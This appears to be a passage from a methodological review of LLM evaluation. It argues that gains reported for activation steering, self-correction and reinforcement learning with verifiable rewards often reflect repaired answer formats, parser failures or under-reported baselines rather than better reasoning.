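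This match is weaker evidence than it looks because steered Llama answered "contradiction" to every question. Its scores are therefore the shares of items with that label, and any intervention strong enough to make it always give that answer would produce the same three scores. Yuan and Vlachos had also tuned the constant to match the vector's effect on the logits. A comparison at lower strengths, where only some answers change, would be more informative. However, when Yuan and Vlachos repeated the comparison with random sampling of tokens, the outputs still agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was at least 0.94).

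The best evidence that the gain doesn't come from better written reasoning is a pilot experiment in which Yuan and Vlachos varied when the vector was active. Steering Llama only while it wrote the final label recovered all the contradictions, while steering only the reasoning before the label recovered none. In the label-only condition, the reasoning was already written when steering began, so the vector couldn't have improved it.

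Their control with shuffled data is harder to interpret. They randomly reassigned the "success" and "failure" tags before computing the vector, and the resulting vector still turned every answer into "contradiction". They take this to mean that the vector follows the label. But random groups should have nearly the same average, so subtracting them should leave mostly noise. Scaling that noise to full length could produce a vector along the label direction if the activations vary most in that direction, but then the vector should point towards "entailment" about half the time, so one successful shuffle doesn't establish much.

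Other researchers have found that vectors in the last layer can act mainly on particular words. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematics, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector in the last layer closed more than half the gap between the base model and the fully trained one. Its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the unsteered model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

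However, a bias towards "To" as the opening word can change the reasoning the model writes next, which a bias in the final label comes too late to do. Sinii and colleagues also got a larger gain from the second-to-last layer, where most of the effect passed through the feed-forward part of the remaining block instead of going straight to the output.

In *Label-free steering* (2026), the late-layer directions of a trained vector lie close to words such as "solution" and "boxed", and many mathematics parsers look for the answer in a LaTeX box. The paper presents this only as a sign of lexical bias, not as an account of what the vector computes. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector taken from layer 10 that makes a reasoning model go back and reconsider earlier steps, although it doesn't directly favour the words that usually signal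 backtracking. Vectors from later layers did favour those words but were less effective. Steering can therefore do more than promote a word, and its effect seems to depend on the layer.

### Where the 100 per cent could have come from

The DeepSeek scores come from the same three tests, again with 100 items each. The last column gives the best score available to a model that always writes the same label. It follows from Llama's results before steering, when it always answered "entailment". (Yuan and Vlachos describe all three sets as balanced, but Llama's 71% on SpartQA and 54% on ProntoQA imply otherwise.)

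| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Labels after steering | Best constant label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR | 0 | 100 | Mixed | 50 |
| SpartQA | 0 | 100 | Mostly "entailment" | 71 |
| ProntoQA | 6 | 94 | Mixed | 54 |

Before steering, the parser could read none of the outputs on CLUTRR and SpartQA, and few on ProntoQA. On the first two tests, the content margin (the part of the gain from items readable both before and after steering) is therefore zero, and all 100 points are format margin. The baseline doesn't measure DeepSeek's reasoning, so the gain can't show that its reasoning improved.

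Yuan and Vlachos also checked whether the unreadable outputs contained correct answers by searching for the words "entailment" and "contradiction" anywhere in the text. With this looser parser, the baseline on CLUTRR was still only 12%. They conclude that the unreadable outputs did not conceal success at the task, and that the vector was a "brute-force label injector" whose label happened to match the correct answer.

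If steering had injected the same label every time, it would have been correct for only half the CLUTRR items. Random labels would have been correct for all 100 about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The labels after steering must therefore have contained information about the individual questions, which a constant push towards one label can't supply. That information came either from the model or from a fault in the experiment.

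DeepSeek may already have been able to solve the problems. If its failures on the main test were also mostly unreadable, subtracting the average failure from the average success would give a direction that partly represents giving a readable answer. Adding that direction could make the model stop and answer without favouring either label. The gain would still come from repairing the format, but the model would really be solving the problems.

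The 12% from the looser parser does little to rule this out. It is far below chance, so most of the outputs probably contained neither word. If the labels it found were right half the time, only about a quarter of the outputs contained a label. The CLUTRR prompt printed in the paper is a question about how two people are related, ending with "Relationship:". It doesn't mention entailment or contradiction, so a sensible reply would be "grandmother". Llama did give readable labels on this test, though, so the actual prompt may have contained instructions that the paper omits.

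The outputs may also have been cut off too early. Yuan and Vlachos stopped every output at 512 tokens, but DeepSeek's R1 models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), allows 32,768 tokens per output. Yuan and Vlachos also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. *DeepSeek-R1* reports more repetition with this method, and DeepSeek's model card recommends some randomness, a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7, to prevent endless repetition. Yuan and Vlachos report that the unsteered outputs did contain loops, as well as unrelated text.

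The exact model is uncertain because the name in the paper, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B, isn't one of the six smaller models that DeepSeek released with R1. The closest match is probably DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, from a later release. NVIDIA's model card for that release gives a limit of 64,000 tokens.

How many answers a 512-token limit cuts off depends on the task. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), a 7B model trained on R1's outputs answered one mathematics problem 500 times, and hardly any answers were shorter than 1,000 tokens. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses below roughly 512 tokens even on basic mathematics. Two small R1 models in *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) had trouble with an easier task, judging the similarity of words in groups of three. Even with 2,000 tokens, they gave no valid answer to 22% and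 7% of the items, and some outputs seemed stuck in a loop. But in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025), R1 models that averaged over 7,000 tokens on competition mathematics needed only about 510 on the WDCT test. On tasks that short, some answers would probably fit within 512 tokens. The limit could therefore explain many of the unreadable outputs here, but perhaps not all 200 on CLUTRR and SpartQA.

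The perfect scores are also hard to explain by hidden ability. Yuan and Vlachos report that steered models write the label immediately, so an 8B model would have had to answer 200 relational questions without an error and without writing out any reasoning.

It is also suspicious that, for all three models on all three tests, accuracy before and after steering adds up to exactly 100%. Steering made every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right. This makes sense for Llama, which switched from one constant label to the other, but not for DeepSeek, whose unreadable outputs had no label to switch. On ProntoQA, DeepSeek's six errors after steering fell on exactly the six items it had got right before. If the errors had fallen at random, the chance of this would be about one in 1.2 billion.

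A scoring script that marked a steered answer right whenever the unsteered answer was wrong would produce this pattern. It would also give a score of 100% on a test with no readable answers. The saved outputs could show whether this happened, but the published figures can't. It would also help to rerun the unsteered baseline with the labels in the prompt, the recommended temperature and enough tokens for DeepSeek to finish. A score close to 100% would make hidden ability the best explanation, while a score near chance would make a fault in the experiment much more likely.

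### When steering makes answers unreadable

Format failures can also make steering look more harmful than it is. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour, such as "be funny", and the tool finds internal features linked to it and changes their strength. The paper applied 14 such descriptions to two Llama models answering 171 MMLU questions with step-by-step reasoning. For comparison, it also tested putting the description in the prompt, with and without steering.

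| Condition | Llama 8B accuracy (%) | Llama 70B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 64.1 | 85.5 |
| Description in the prompt | 66.2 | 86.9 |
| Auto Steer | 46.3 | 73.4 |
| Both | 52.9 | 79.0 |

Auto Steer reduced accuracy by 17.8 points on the 8B model and 12.1 points on the 70B model. The models had to mark their final choice with an answer tag, and Sprejer and colleagues counted every response without a valid tag as wrong. They don't report how many responses lacked one. If every unsteered response had a valid tag, and steering removed tags without changing any answers, losing 28% of the tags would explain the whole drop on the 8B model, and losing 14% would explain it on the 70B model.

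Some of the harm is real. Sprejer and colleagues found that missing tags were associated with incoherent text, and a rambling response with no final answer is useless to the user. GPT-4o-mini rated the 8B model's coherence on a five-point scale, and the score fell from 4.57 to 2.24. This decline is serious, but it is different from losing the ability to answer MMLU questions.

They argue that steering disrupts the reasoning itself. Part of their evidence is that less coherent responses were less accurate, with a correlation of about 0.30 on both models. The scoring rule creates some of that correlation, since incoherent responses more often lack a tag and a response without a tag is always scored as wrong. Their results for "educational" steering also suggest that the model retained some of the ability it seemed to have lost. Auto Steer reduced the 8B model's accuracy to 24.7%, about chance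 level. When the prompt also asked for an educational style, accuracy under steering recovered to 50.9%. A request about style can't supply facts about law or chemistry, so it must have helped the model use or express information it already had.

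## Self-correction gains divided into changed answers and repaired formats

Self-correction, which means asking a model to review its own answer, is simpler than steering because it needs only a second prompt. Researchers disagree about whether it works. Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models tended to do worse on reasoning problems when they revised their answers without outside feedback, while other papers report gains. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) argue in *The Calibration Floor* that much of the apparent gain or harm comes from the parser, and they give a way to measure how much.

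### A second chance for the parser

Chen and colleagues asked each model to reason through a question and end with four hash signs followed by its answer. They showed the model its response and asked it to review the reasoning and answer again, up to twice, without saying whether it had been right. They counted unreadable answers as wrong. Their main results cover 29 combinations of model, test and prompt, using four Qwen3.5 models (0.8B to 9B) and Gemma-4-12B.

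Suppose a model works out that a train journey takes 42 minutes but hits its token limit before it writes the last line. The parser finds no answer, so the model gets no point. The review prompt then asks for only a sentence or two and the answer, so the model has room to write "42" and gets the point, although it has not corrected anything. If the review prompt instead invites a full new derivation, a model that wrote "42" in time on the first turn may run out of tokens on the second and lose the point.

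To separate such cases from real corrections, Chen and colleagues sort the items by whether the parser could read the answer only before the review, only after it, both times or never. Let y₀ be 1 if the first answer scored as right and 0 if not, and let y₁ be the same for the revised answer. The change in accuracy is the average of y₁ − y₀ over all items. Since every item belongs to exactly one group, we can add up each group's contribution to get the total change.

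If both answers are readable, the group contributes its wrong-to-right changes minus its right-to-wrong changes. This is the *content margin*. If only the revised answer is readable, y₀ must be 0, so the group adds one point for each revised answer that is right. If only the first answer is readable, y₁ must be 0, and the group loses a point for each first answer that was right. Items that were never readable add nothing. Therefore

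total change = content margin + format recovered − format lost

Here is an invented example with 100 items:

| Answer readable | Items | Right before | Right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 70 | 53 | 54 | +1 |
| Only after | 20 | 0 | 14 | +14 |
| Only before | 4 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Never | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All items | 100 | 56 | 68 | +12 |

Among the 70 items in the top row, four answers changed from wrong to right and three from right to wrong, so the content margin is 4 − 3 = 1 point. The format margin is 14 − 3 = 11 points, which brings the total gain in accuracy to 12 points.

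The arithmetic is exact, but the model's answers may have improved by more than one point, because some of the 14 recovered answers may be real corrections of mistakes that the parser couldn't see. Chen and colleagues put the true effect between the content margin minus the format lost and the content margin plus the format recovered, which here means between −2 and +15. That range is too narrow. Six of the recovered answers were wrong, and the model might have had all six right before the review. The six items that were never readable could also have changed in either direction. Allowing for every possibility gives a range from −14 to +22, so we need other evidence about what the unreadable outputs contained.

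### Large gains with almost no changed answers

The table shows some of the results in percentage points. (Rounding means that the rows don't always add up exactly.)

| Model and test | Total change | Content margin | Format recovered | Format lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.8 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Qwen 4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Qwen 2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | 10.7 | 0.3 |
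| Gemma 12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Qwen 2B, ARC | −2.3 | −5.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

In the twelve combinations where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, format effects exceeded content effects by a median of 5.5 points (p = 0.0017). The content effect was larger in two of the twelve, both with the 2B model. The p-value is probably too small, because it was calculated as if the twelve results were independent, when many share a model or a set of questions.

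Gemma changed no readable answers on any of its three tests, and the larger Qwen models rarely changed one on MMLU or GSM8K. The 0.8B and 2B models changed 7% to 20% of their readable answers in five of six combinations of model and test, and in all five they lost more right answers than they gained. For the models of 4B and above, Chen and colleagues estimate that even a perfect choice of which readable answers to revise would add at most 3.6 points, which also limits the gain from revising only low-confidence answers.

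A grading fault affects the content margin much less if it applies equally to both answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, simple text matching rejected 92 of the 4B model's 326 readable answers that an algebra program accepted. Switching to the algebra program left the content margin unchanged.

### One model, two sets of prompts

The apparent effect of a review can change sign with the prompts. Chen and colleagues' original prompts showed the place for the answer as a bracketed placeholder, which the models sometimes copied. The original review prompt also led to long derivations that hit the token limit. The repaired prompts used a worked example, asked for a brief review and allowed more tokens. Of the eight combinations that Chen and colleagues ran with both sets, these four changed sign:

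| Model and test | Original: total | Original: format margin | Repaired: total | Repaired: format margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.8B, GSM8K | −9.0 | −10.3 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 4B, GSM8K | −6.8 | −6.5 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Qwen 2B, MMLU | −5.3 | −5.7 | +8.0 | +10.3 |
| Qwen 0.8B, ARC | +0.7 | −3.7 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

The content margin is the total margin minus the format margin. On GSM8K and MMLU, it changes by less than 3 points while the total changes by 8 to 13. On ARC, the content margin falls from +4.4 to −4.7 and the format margin rises, so the reversal there is due to changed answers. Chen and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the format margin follows the total more closely than the content margin does in every case. They also repaired a multiple-choice parser that had accepted stray letters, which makes the comparison less clear for MMLU and ARC than for GSM8K.

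When only the wording of the review prompt changed, so that it told the 4B model to re-derive its MMLU answers step by step, the format margin fell from +10.5 to −1.0. The content margin stayed at zero, so even this instruction produced no net correction among the readable answers.

Published methods can have similar problems on new models. IoE, a 2024 method, tells the model to keep its answer if it is confident and otherwise to update it. With this method, GPT-3.5's reported accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.9% to 78.5%. When Chen and colleagues ran the published prompts on Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.2%, with a content margin of +0.5 points. The method expects the answer between pairs of hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings. The Qwen result is weak evidence about the original one, because OpenAI has retired that version of GPT-3.5.

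### Asking for the answer again

If the model had already reached an answer that the parser couldn't find, that answer should be recoverable without a review. To test this, Chen and colleagues added the words "Therefore, my final answer is" to the unreadable first responses and had the model continue for at most 32 tokens, which leaves little room for new reasoning. They also tried this *forced continuation* on 40 readable responses per combination, and required it to reproduce the original answer at least 90% of the time. Eight of ten combinations met that requirement, including the five below. The percentages are shares of the unreadable first responses.

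| Model and test | Right after forced continuation (%) | Right after full revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, GSM8K | 64 | 19 |
| Qwen 4B, TruthfulQA | 57 | 38 |
| Qwen 9B, MMLU | 66 | 70 |
| Qwen 4B, MMLU | 41 | 56 |
| Qwen 4B, CommonsenseQA | 27 | 47 |

On GSM8K, forced continuation recovered the right answer from 63.5% of unreadable first responses, compared with 19.2% for full revision. The model had evidently worked out many of these answers already. The percentages match 33 and 10 out of 52 responses, but only about 12 first responses were unreadable with the repaired prompts, so the comparison must come from the original prompts. Because revisions under those prompts also often ran out of tokens, the comparison doesn't show that revision is generally worse than asking again.

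Chen and colleagues count a combination as support for their explanation if forced continuation recovers at least 80% as many right answers as revision does. Six of the eight combinations meet this rule. The rule is lenient, since revision recovered more right answers than forced continuation in five of the eight.

One likely reason is that some responses stopped before the model had reached an answer. A review gives the model more tokens to finish the calculation, which neither repairs a format nor corrects a mistake. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a model limited to 512 tokens on GSM8K got 99.0% of the questions right when it finished in time and 31.8% when it was cut off.

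*ThinkBit* (2026) reports a similar effect in a comparison of compressed versions of Qwen3-1.7B on 500 MATH problems. One version scored 39.0% and a larger one 27.8% when both had to finish on their own within 32,000 tokens. When the software stopped the reasoning after 16,000 tokens and forced an answer, they scored 41.0% and 41.4%, which shows that the smaller version's lead had come from finishing more often.

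### Making every answer readable

A forced continuation can still produce text that the parser can't read. *Constrained decoding* prevents this by setting the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity, so softmax gives it a probability of zero. Chen and colleagues kept the first and revised responses fixed, added a request for a single-letter final answer, and allowed only the option letters as the next token. For GSM8K, they allowed up to eight tokens of digits and number punctuation. Every answer in the 14 combinations they tested became readable.

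If the original gain came from readability, it should now shrink towards the original content margin. Chen and colleagues measure how much of the gap closes:

closure = 1 − |T′ − C| / |T − C|

For the 9B model on MMLU, re-extraction reduced the apparent gain, measured as total change, from 14.5 points (T) to 5.3 (T′). The original content margin (C) was 0.8 points, so re-extraction closed 67% of the gap between the total change and the content margin (1 − (T′ − C)/(T − C) = 1 − 4.5/13.7).

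Chen and colleagues report a median closure of 71% across eight combinations with at least 8% unreadable first answers, but only six combinations in their table meet that threshold, with closures from 55% to 85%. For the 0.8B model on MMLU, an apparent gain of 2.0 points became a loss of 1.7 points.

The remaining gains on MMLU, 5.3 points for the 9B model and 4.8 for the 4B model, have at least two possible explanations. The review may have corrected some answers that were unreadable at first. Or the forced letter may be a poor record of the first response, since asking for it is a new prompt.

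The results from forced continuation support the second explanation more than the first for the 9B model. About 20% of its first answers were unreadable, and forced continuation got 66% of those right. Counting these correct answers in the first score would leave a gain of only about 1.5 points. The same calculation leaves a gain of nearly 3 points for the 4B model. It may understate both gains because it gives no credit for revised answers that were still unreadable. When a response stops halfway through its reasoning, a short continuation in the model's own words may work better than a single forced letter.

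Other work supports the idea that readable answers are not necessarily better answers. In *The Format Tax* (2026), constrained decoding raised the share of outputs in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy, which counted right answers in any format, fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. The small drop suggests that constraints can also change answers. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by constraining only the final answer and leaving the reasoning free. The same design made every output readable in *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026).

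### How far the result extends

The review helps determine which items the parser can read both before and after it, so these items are not a random sample. Statisticians face the same problem when a treatment affects whose outcomes they can observe. *Conformalized Lee Inference* (2026) uses the term "always-selected" for cases that would be observed with or without the treatment. In a medical trial, researchers usually can't tell which patients belong to that group, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. A language model can answer under both conditions, so we can identify these items. The content margin is correct for them, but it may not hold for the items the parser missed.

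This matters most for the two large models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 to 27.5 points in five combinations, and the content margin was zero in all five. Chen and colleagues suggest that format effects may grow with scale. But between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, perhaps because these models write at length and ran out of tokens. Only 51% of Hy3's MMLU items were readable both times. The provider also withdrew Hy3 during the experiment, which left 153 of the planned 200 MMLU items. These results reflect the test's token limit more than the models' ability to correct themselves.

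Chen and colleagues did not formally preregister their analysis. They thought of the split after examining their first 16 combinations, and they had seen early results when they set the limit for admitting a combination (fewer than 25% unreadable answers before and after). They also repaired the parser for forced continuation after inspecting its failures, and added constrained re-extraction in response to outside reviewers. None of this affects the arithmetic, but they had some freedom to choose which results to emphasise.

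The paper found a real gain on TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers. The 4B model's content margin was 3.0 points. The paper counts the 9B model as another example, but its content margin of 0.7 points is a net gain of about three questions out of 400.

Their tests also leave out tasks whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, where a review should help most. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on one such task, SAT, which requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A review raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%.

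Stav and colleagues' main results don't include parse rates, so some of the 32.5% of Mistral's answers that went from wrong to right may have been unreadable at first. But they also found larger gains on the subtasks of a reasoning test where answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65), which format repair alone wouldn't obviously produce.

A large gain from changed answers doesn't show that a model found a mistake, because it may have solved the problem again from scratch. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) compares a stronger model's revisions of a weaker model's answers with two controls. In one, the stronger model saw only the question. In the other, it got the same review prompt with an empty draft. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, revision raised accuracy from 33.3% to 87.4% for one pair of models, but the stronger model scored 89.9% with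 no draft.

The empty draft had a much larger effect on programming problems. A code stub with no solution in it raised the stronger models' scores by 25.9 and 42.9 points over a direct request. Ning and colleagues suggest that the stub prompted the models to fill in the surrounding code and return a complete program. If so, much of that gain also came from repairing the format.

### Before applying the split to steering

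The same four groups also work for comparing a steered model with an unsteered one, provided both answer the same items and enough items have readable answers in both conditions. At least two of the DeepSeek tests in the previous section have too few such items.

Dropping unreadable answers is risky because steering can affect which answers are unreadable. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered models' internal activations and asked the models whether anything had changed. In a test on three models, 14.4% of answers were unreadable after a real alteration and 11.1% after a sham one. Ferrara used d′ to measure how well the answers distinguished real alterations from sham ones, where zero means they didn't distinguish them at all. The d′ was +0.022 when unreadable answers were dropped and −0.061 when they were counted as "no evidence of a change". Both values are close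 to zero, but the choice of scoring rule reversed the sign.

Refusals to choose need a group of their own. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, steered Qwen2.5-7B to reduce stereotyping on BBQ, a test that offers "unknown" as an option. For questions whose context doesn't settle the answer, BBQ computes

bias score = share of items answered × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

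A vector that only makes the model choose "unknown" more often will bring this score closer to zero. Steering lowered the score in all 11 categories. For questions that had an answer, BBQ calculates the bias score only from items on which the model named a group, and that score fell in only eight categories. In the religion category, accuracy on those questions dropped from 48.4% to 8.4% because the model kept choosing "unknown". Every such answer is readable, so the shift would count as a change in content under Chen and colleagues' split.

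Li and colleagues found that changes in how often the model answered explained more than half of the score change in only 17% of 99 configurations, and Llama-3.2-3B showed almost no such effect. Researchers therefore have to measure the answer rate for each model and vector. A random vector of the same length is a useful control, and on BBQ's age questions it had almost no effect.

The content margin would also include the effect of a label bias, since a model that answers "contradiction" to everything gives only readable answers. The split therefore needs an accompanying test, such as the cross-rule transfer that Yuan and Vlachos used.

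Constrained re-extraction also requires switching off any steering vector while the model chooses the final letter for both responses. An active vector can push the model towards a letter regardless of the response's content. With the vector off, the letter depends only on the written text and the request for an answer. The self-correction experiments met this condition because the same unmodified model chose the letter for both responses.

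## Reinforcement-learning gains measured against under-reported starting scores

Further training can repair a model's answer format just as a second prompt can. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model attempts problems with known answers, usually in mathematics. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples several attempts at each problem and compares each reward r with the average for the group:

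advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

Correct answers seemed essential to this process, so several papers from 2025 caused surprise. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the answer check with a coin flip. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Other papers, including *Learning to Reason without External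 Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used no answers and rewarded the model for being confident.

### The audit of seven papers

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) audited these four papers and three others without running any models. They compared each paper's starting score with scores for the same model in Qwen's own releases or in the standardised re-evaluation from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). They concluded that most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and that some trained models did worse than the untrained model would have done in a proper test.

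The table compares MATH-500 scores in the same way. Its fourth column lists the scores Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the untrained models.

| Paper and reward | Model | Start in the paper (%) | Start elsewhere (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, format only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 63.2 |
| Shao and colleagues, random | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 |
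| Shao and colleagues, correct answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, one example | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues, confidence | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.4 | 82.9 | 88.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues, confidence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 3.3 | 53.0 |

Measured against the higher starting scores, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from one example shrinks from 37.6 to 21.9. Only the format reward, which a response earned by putting anything in a LaTeX box, left a model scoring below its properly measured starting score. That result depends on when training stopped, since the same run scored 71.4% after 150 steps and 63.2% after 300.

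Chandak and colleagues also compared some trained models, tested without worked examples, with untrained models that had a few in the prompt. They concede that this isn't entirely fair, but argue that training which improves reasoning should at least beat a prompt change that requires no training. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest how demanding that standard is. When they put another of their training problems, about wind pressure on a sail, in the prompt with a model-written solution, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 75.4%. Training on the problem reached 79.2%, so prompting alone achieved most of the gain. The choice of example matters a great deal, though, since Qwen's four official examples raised the same model only to 59.2%.

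### One untrained model, five prompts

The chat template is one likely reason for the low starting scores. In a 2025 study of R1-Zero-like training, which applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen's mathematics models scored much better without a template. These models may have learned from text in which a solution directly followed a bare question, without chat markers. Putting the template around every problem lowers the starting score. Training with the same template then adapts the model to it, so part of the gain only restores what the template took away. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, by contrast, lost accuracy without their templates.

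Wording inside the template matters too. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Readable answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| "Math Problem:" and the question | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| From SimpleRL-Zoo, a training project | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| From *A Sober Look* | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| Placeholder text ("Lorem ipsum…") | 68.8 | 84.1 |

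Switching from Qwen's default prompt to the one in *A Sober Look* adds 12.2 points, most of the 14.9-point gap between the two published baselines. The parser, sampling settings or token limit could account for the rest.

Unreadable answers explain only part of the differences between prompts. The placeholder text raises the share of readable answers by 5 percentage points but accuracy by 19. Among readable answers, accuracy rises from about 63% to 82%, so the model must also be writing better solutions. An under-reported starting score can therefore come from a prompt that makes the model reason badly or from a parser that misses its answers. Shao and colleagues note that random text doesn't always help, so the 68.8% accuracy with placeholder text is closer to a lucky maximum than to a fair baseline.

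*Spurious Rewards*, a short review by researchers at the chip company Graphcore, corrects for the low starting score by subtracting about 15 points from every gain. This leaves roughly 15 points for correct rewards, 10 for incorrect ones, 5 for random ones and none for the format reward. The subtraction is valid only if a better prompt would leave the trained model's score unchanged. If a better prompt raised the scores before and after training equally, the original gains would stand.

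Shao and colleagues' own experiments support the subtraction, at least for prompts. They trained and tested the model with each of the five prompts and found that the first three led to similar final accuracy, although their starting scores ranged from 49.4% to 63.2%. A better prompt therefore mostly shrank the gain. In their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they say that their results hold across prompts, which is true of the direction of the effect but not its size. The audit did not test the subtraction directly by running the trained weights through the better harness.

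### Outputs that never reach an answer

Wang and colleagues suspected that format accounted for some of their gain. Before training, only 60% of the 1.5B model's MATH-500 outputs contained a boxed answer. They trained the model on the wind-pressure problem alone, but rewarded any answer the checker could parse, right or wrong. This raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 65.4%, while rewarding the correct answer raised it to 72.8%. Rewarding format alone produced about 80% of the gain on MATH-500, and about two thirds of the average gain on six mathematics tests.

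A better parser would not have raised the baseline score much. Wang and colleagues used a larger model, QwQ-32B, to look for a correct answer anywhere in the untrained model's outputs, boxed or not. It found one in 35.8% of them, almost the same as the official score. The parser had missed few correct answers because many outputs were stuck in a loop. When asked for the roots of an equation, the untrained model wrote "Highlight" repeatedly and never gave an answer. About 40% of the 1.5B model's outputs and 20% of the 7B model's contained such repetition, compared with about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

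The usual notion of format failure is too narrow for problems of this kind. A model that stops looping may solve problems it could not finish before, which is a real improvement for its users. But it may already have been able to do the mathematics, and a different prompt or sampling temperature might also have stopped the loop. Wang and colleagues tested MATH-500 with greedy decoding (temperature 0), while Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned the temperature for each model. Their prompts and token limits also differed, so we can't tell from the published scores how much of the gap between 36.0% and 51.7% is due to temperature.

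Some of Wang and colleagues' other controls raised the score while giving the model almost no information about mathematics. They replaced the answer to the wind-pressure problem, 12.8, with 929725, which the model would essentially never produce. The model therefore received no useful reward, but accuracy still reached 64.4%. Twenty steps of training that only made the model's choice of tokens more random raised accuracy to 63.4%. Both results are close to the format reward's, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the second is also due to format. Accuracy reached only 57.0% when the answer was replaced with 4, a wrong answer that the model could plausibly give.

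The remaining 7.4-point gap between the format reward and the correct answer is the best evidence that the one example did more than stop the loops. MATH-500 accuracy also kept rising after the share of boxed answers levelled off.

### Rewarding confidence

Prabhudesai and colleagues reward models for confidence, measured as low entropy, which means that the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. They write that Qwen's mathematics models start with scores at "zero or near zero" because they follow instructions poorly. But their table comparing rewards gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct a baseline of 83.4% on MATH-500, close to the 82.9% that Hochlehnert and colleagues report. From that baseline, the confidence reward adds only 4.8 points, and a format reward alone adds 3.9.

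Format explains less of the gain for other models. On the same test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 6.1 points from the confidence reward and 1.2 from the format reward. Prabhudesai and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that the model is "actually learning to think through difficult problems". Their evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because on every test except GSM8K they trained on the test questions, though without the answers. On GSM8K, which had separate training problems, the confidence reward did slightly worse than the format reward for three of six models and at most one point better for two others. Only Mistral-7B did clearly better with the confidence reward, scoring 49.2% rather than 39.3%.

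Prabhudesai and colleagues also tried random rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On all five of their tests, the scores were within half a point of those for the format reward. Both rewards raised scores slightly over the baseline, by far less than the 21.4 points that the mathematics base model gained from random rewards.

Zhao and colleagues use a related measure of confidence. Before training, their Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 9.0% on MATH-500 but only 0.2% on GSM8K. GSM8K's school arithmetic is much easier, so an inability to do arithmetic can't explain the lower score. They describe the untrained model's output as repetitive, and training reduced the gibberish. Its GSM8K score rose to 71.1%, but most of that gain probably came from producing usable answers.

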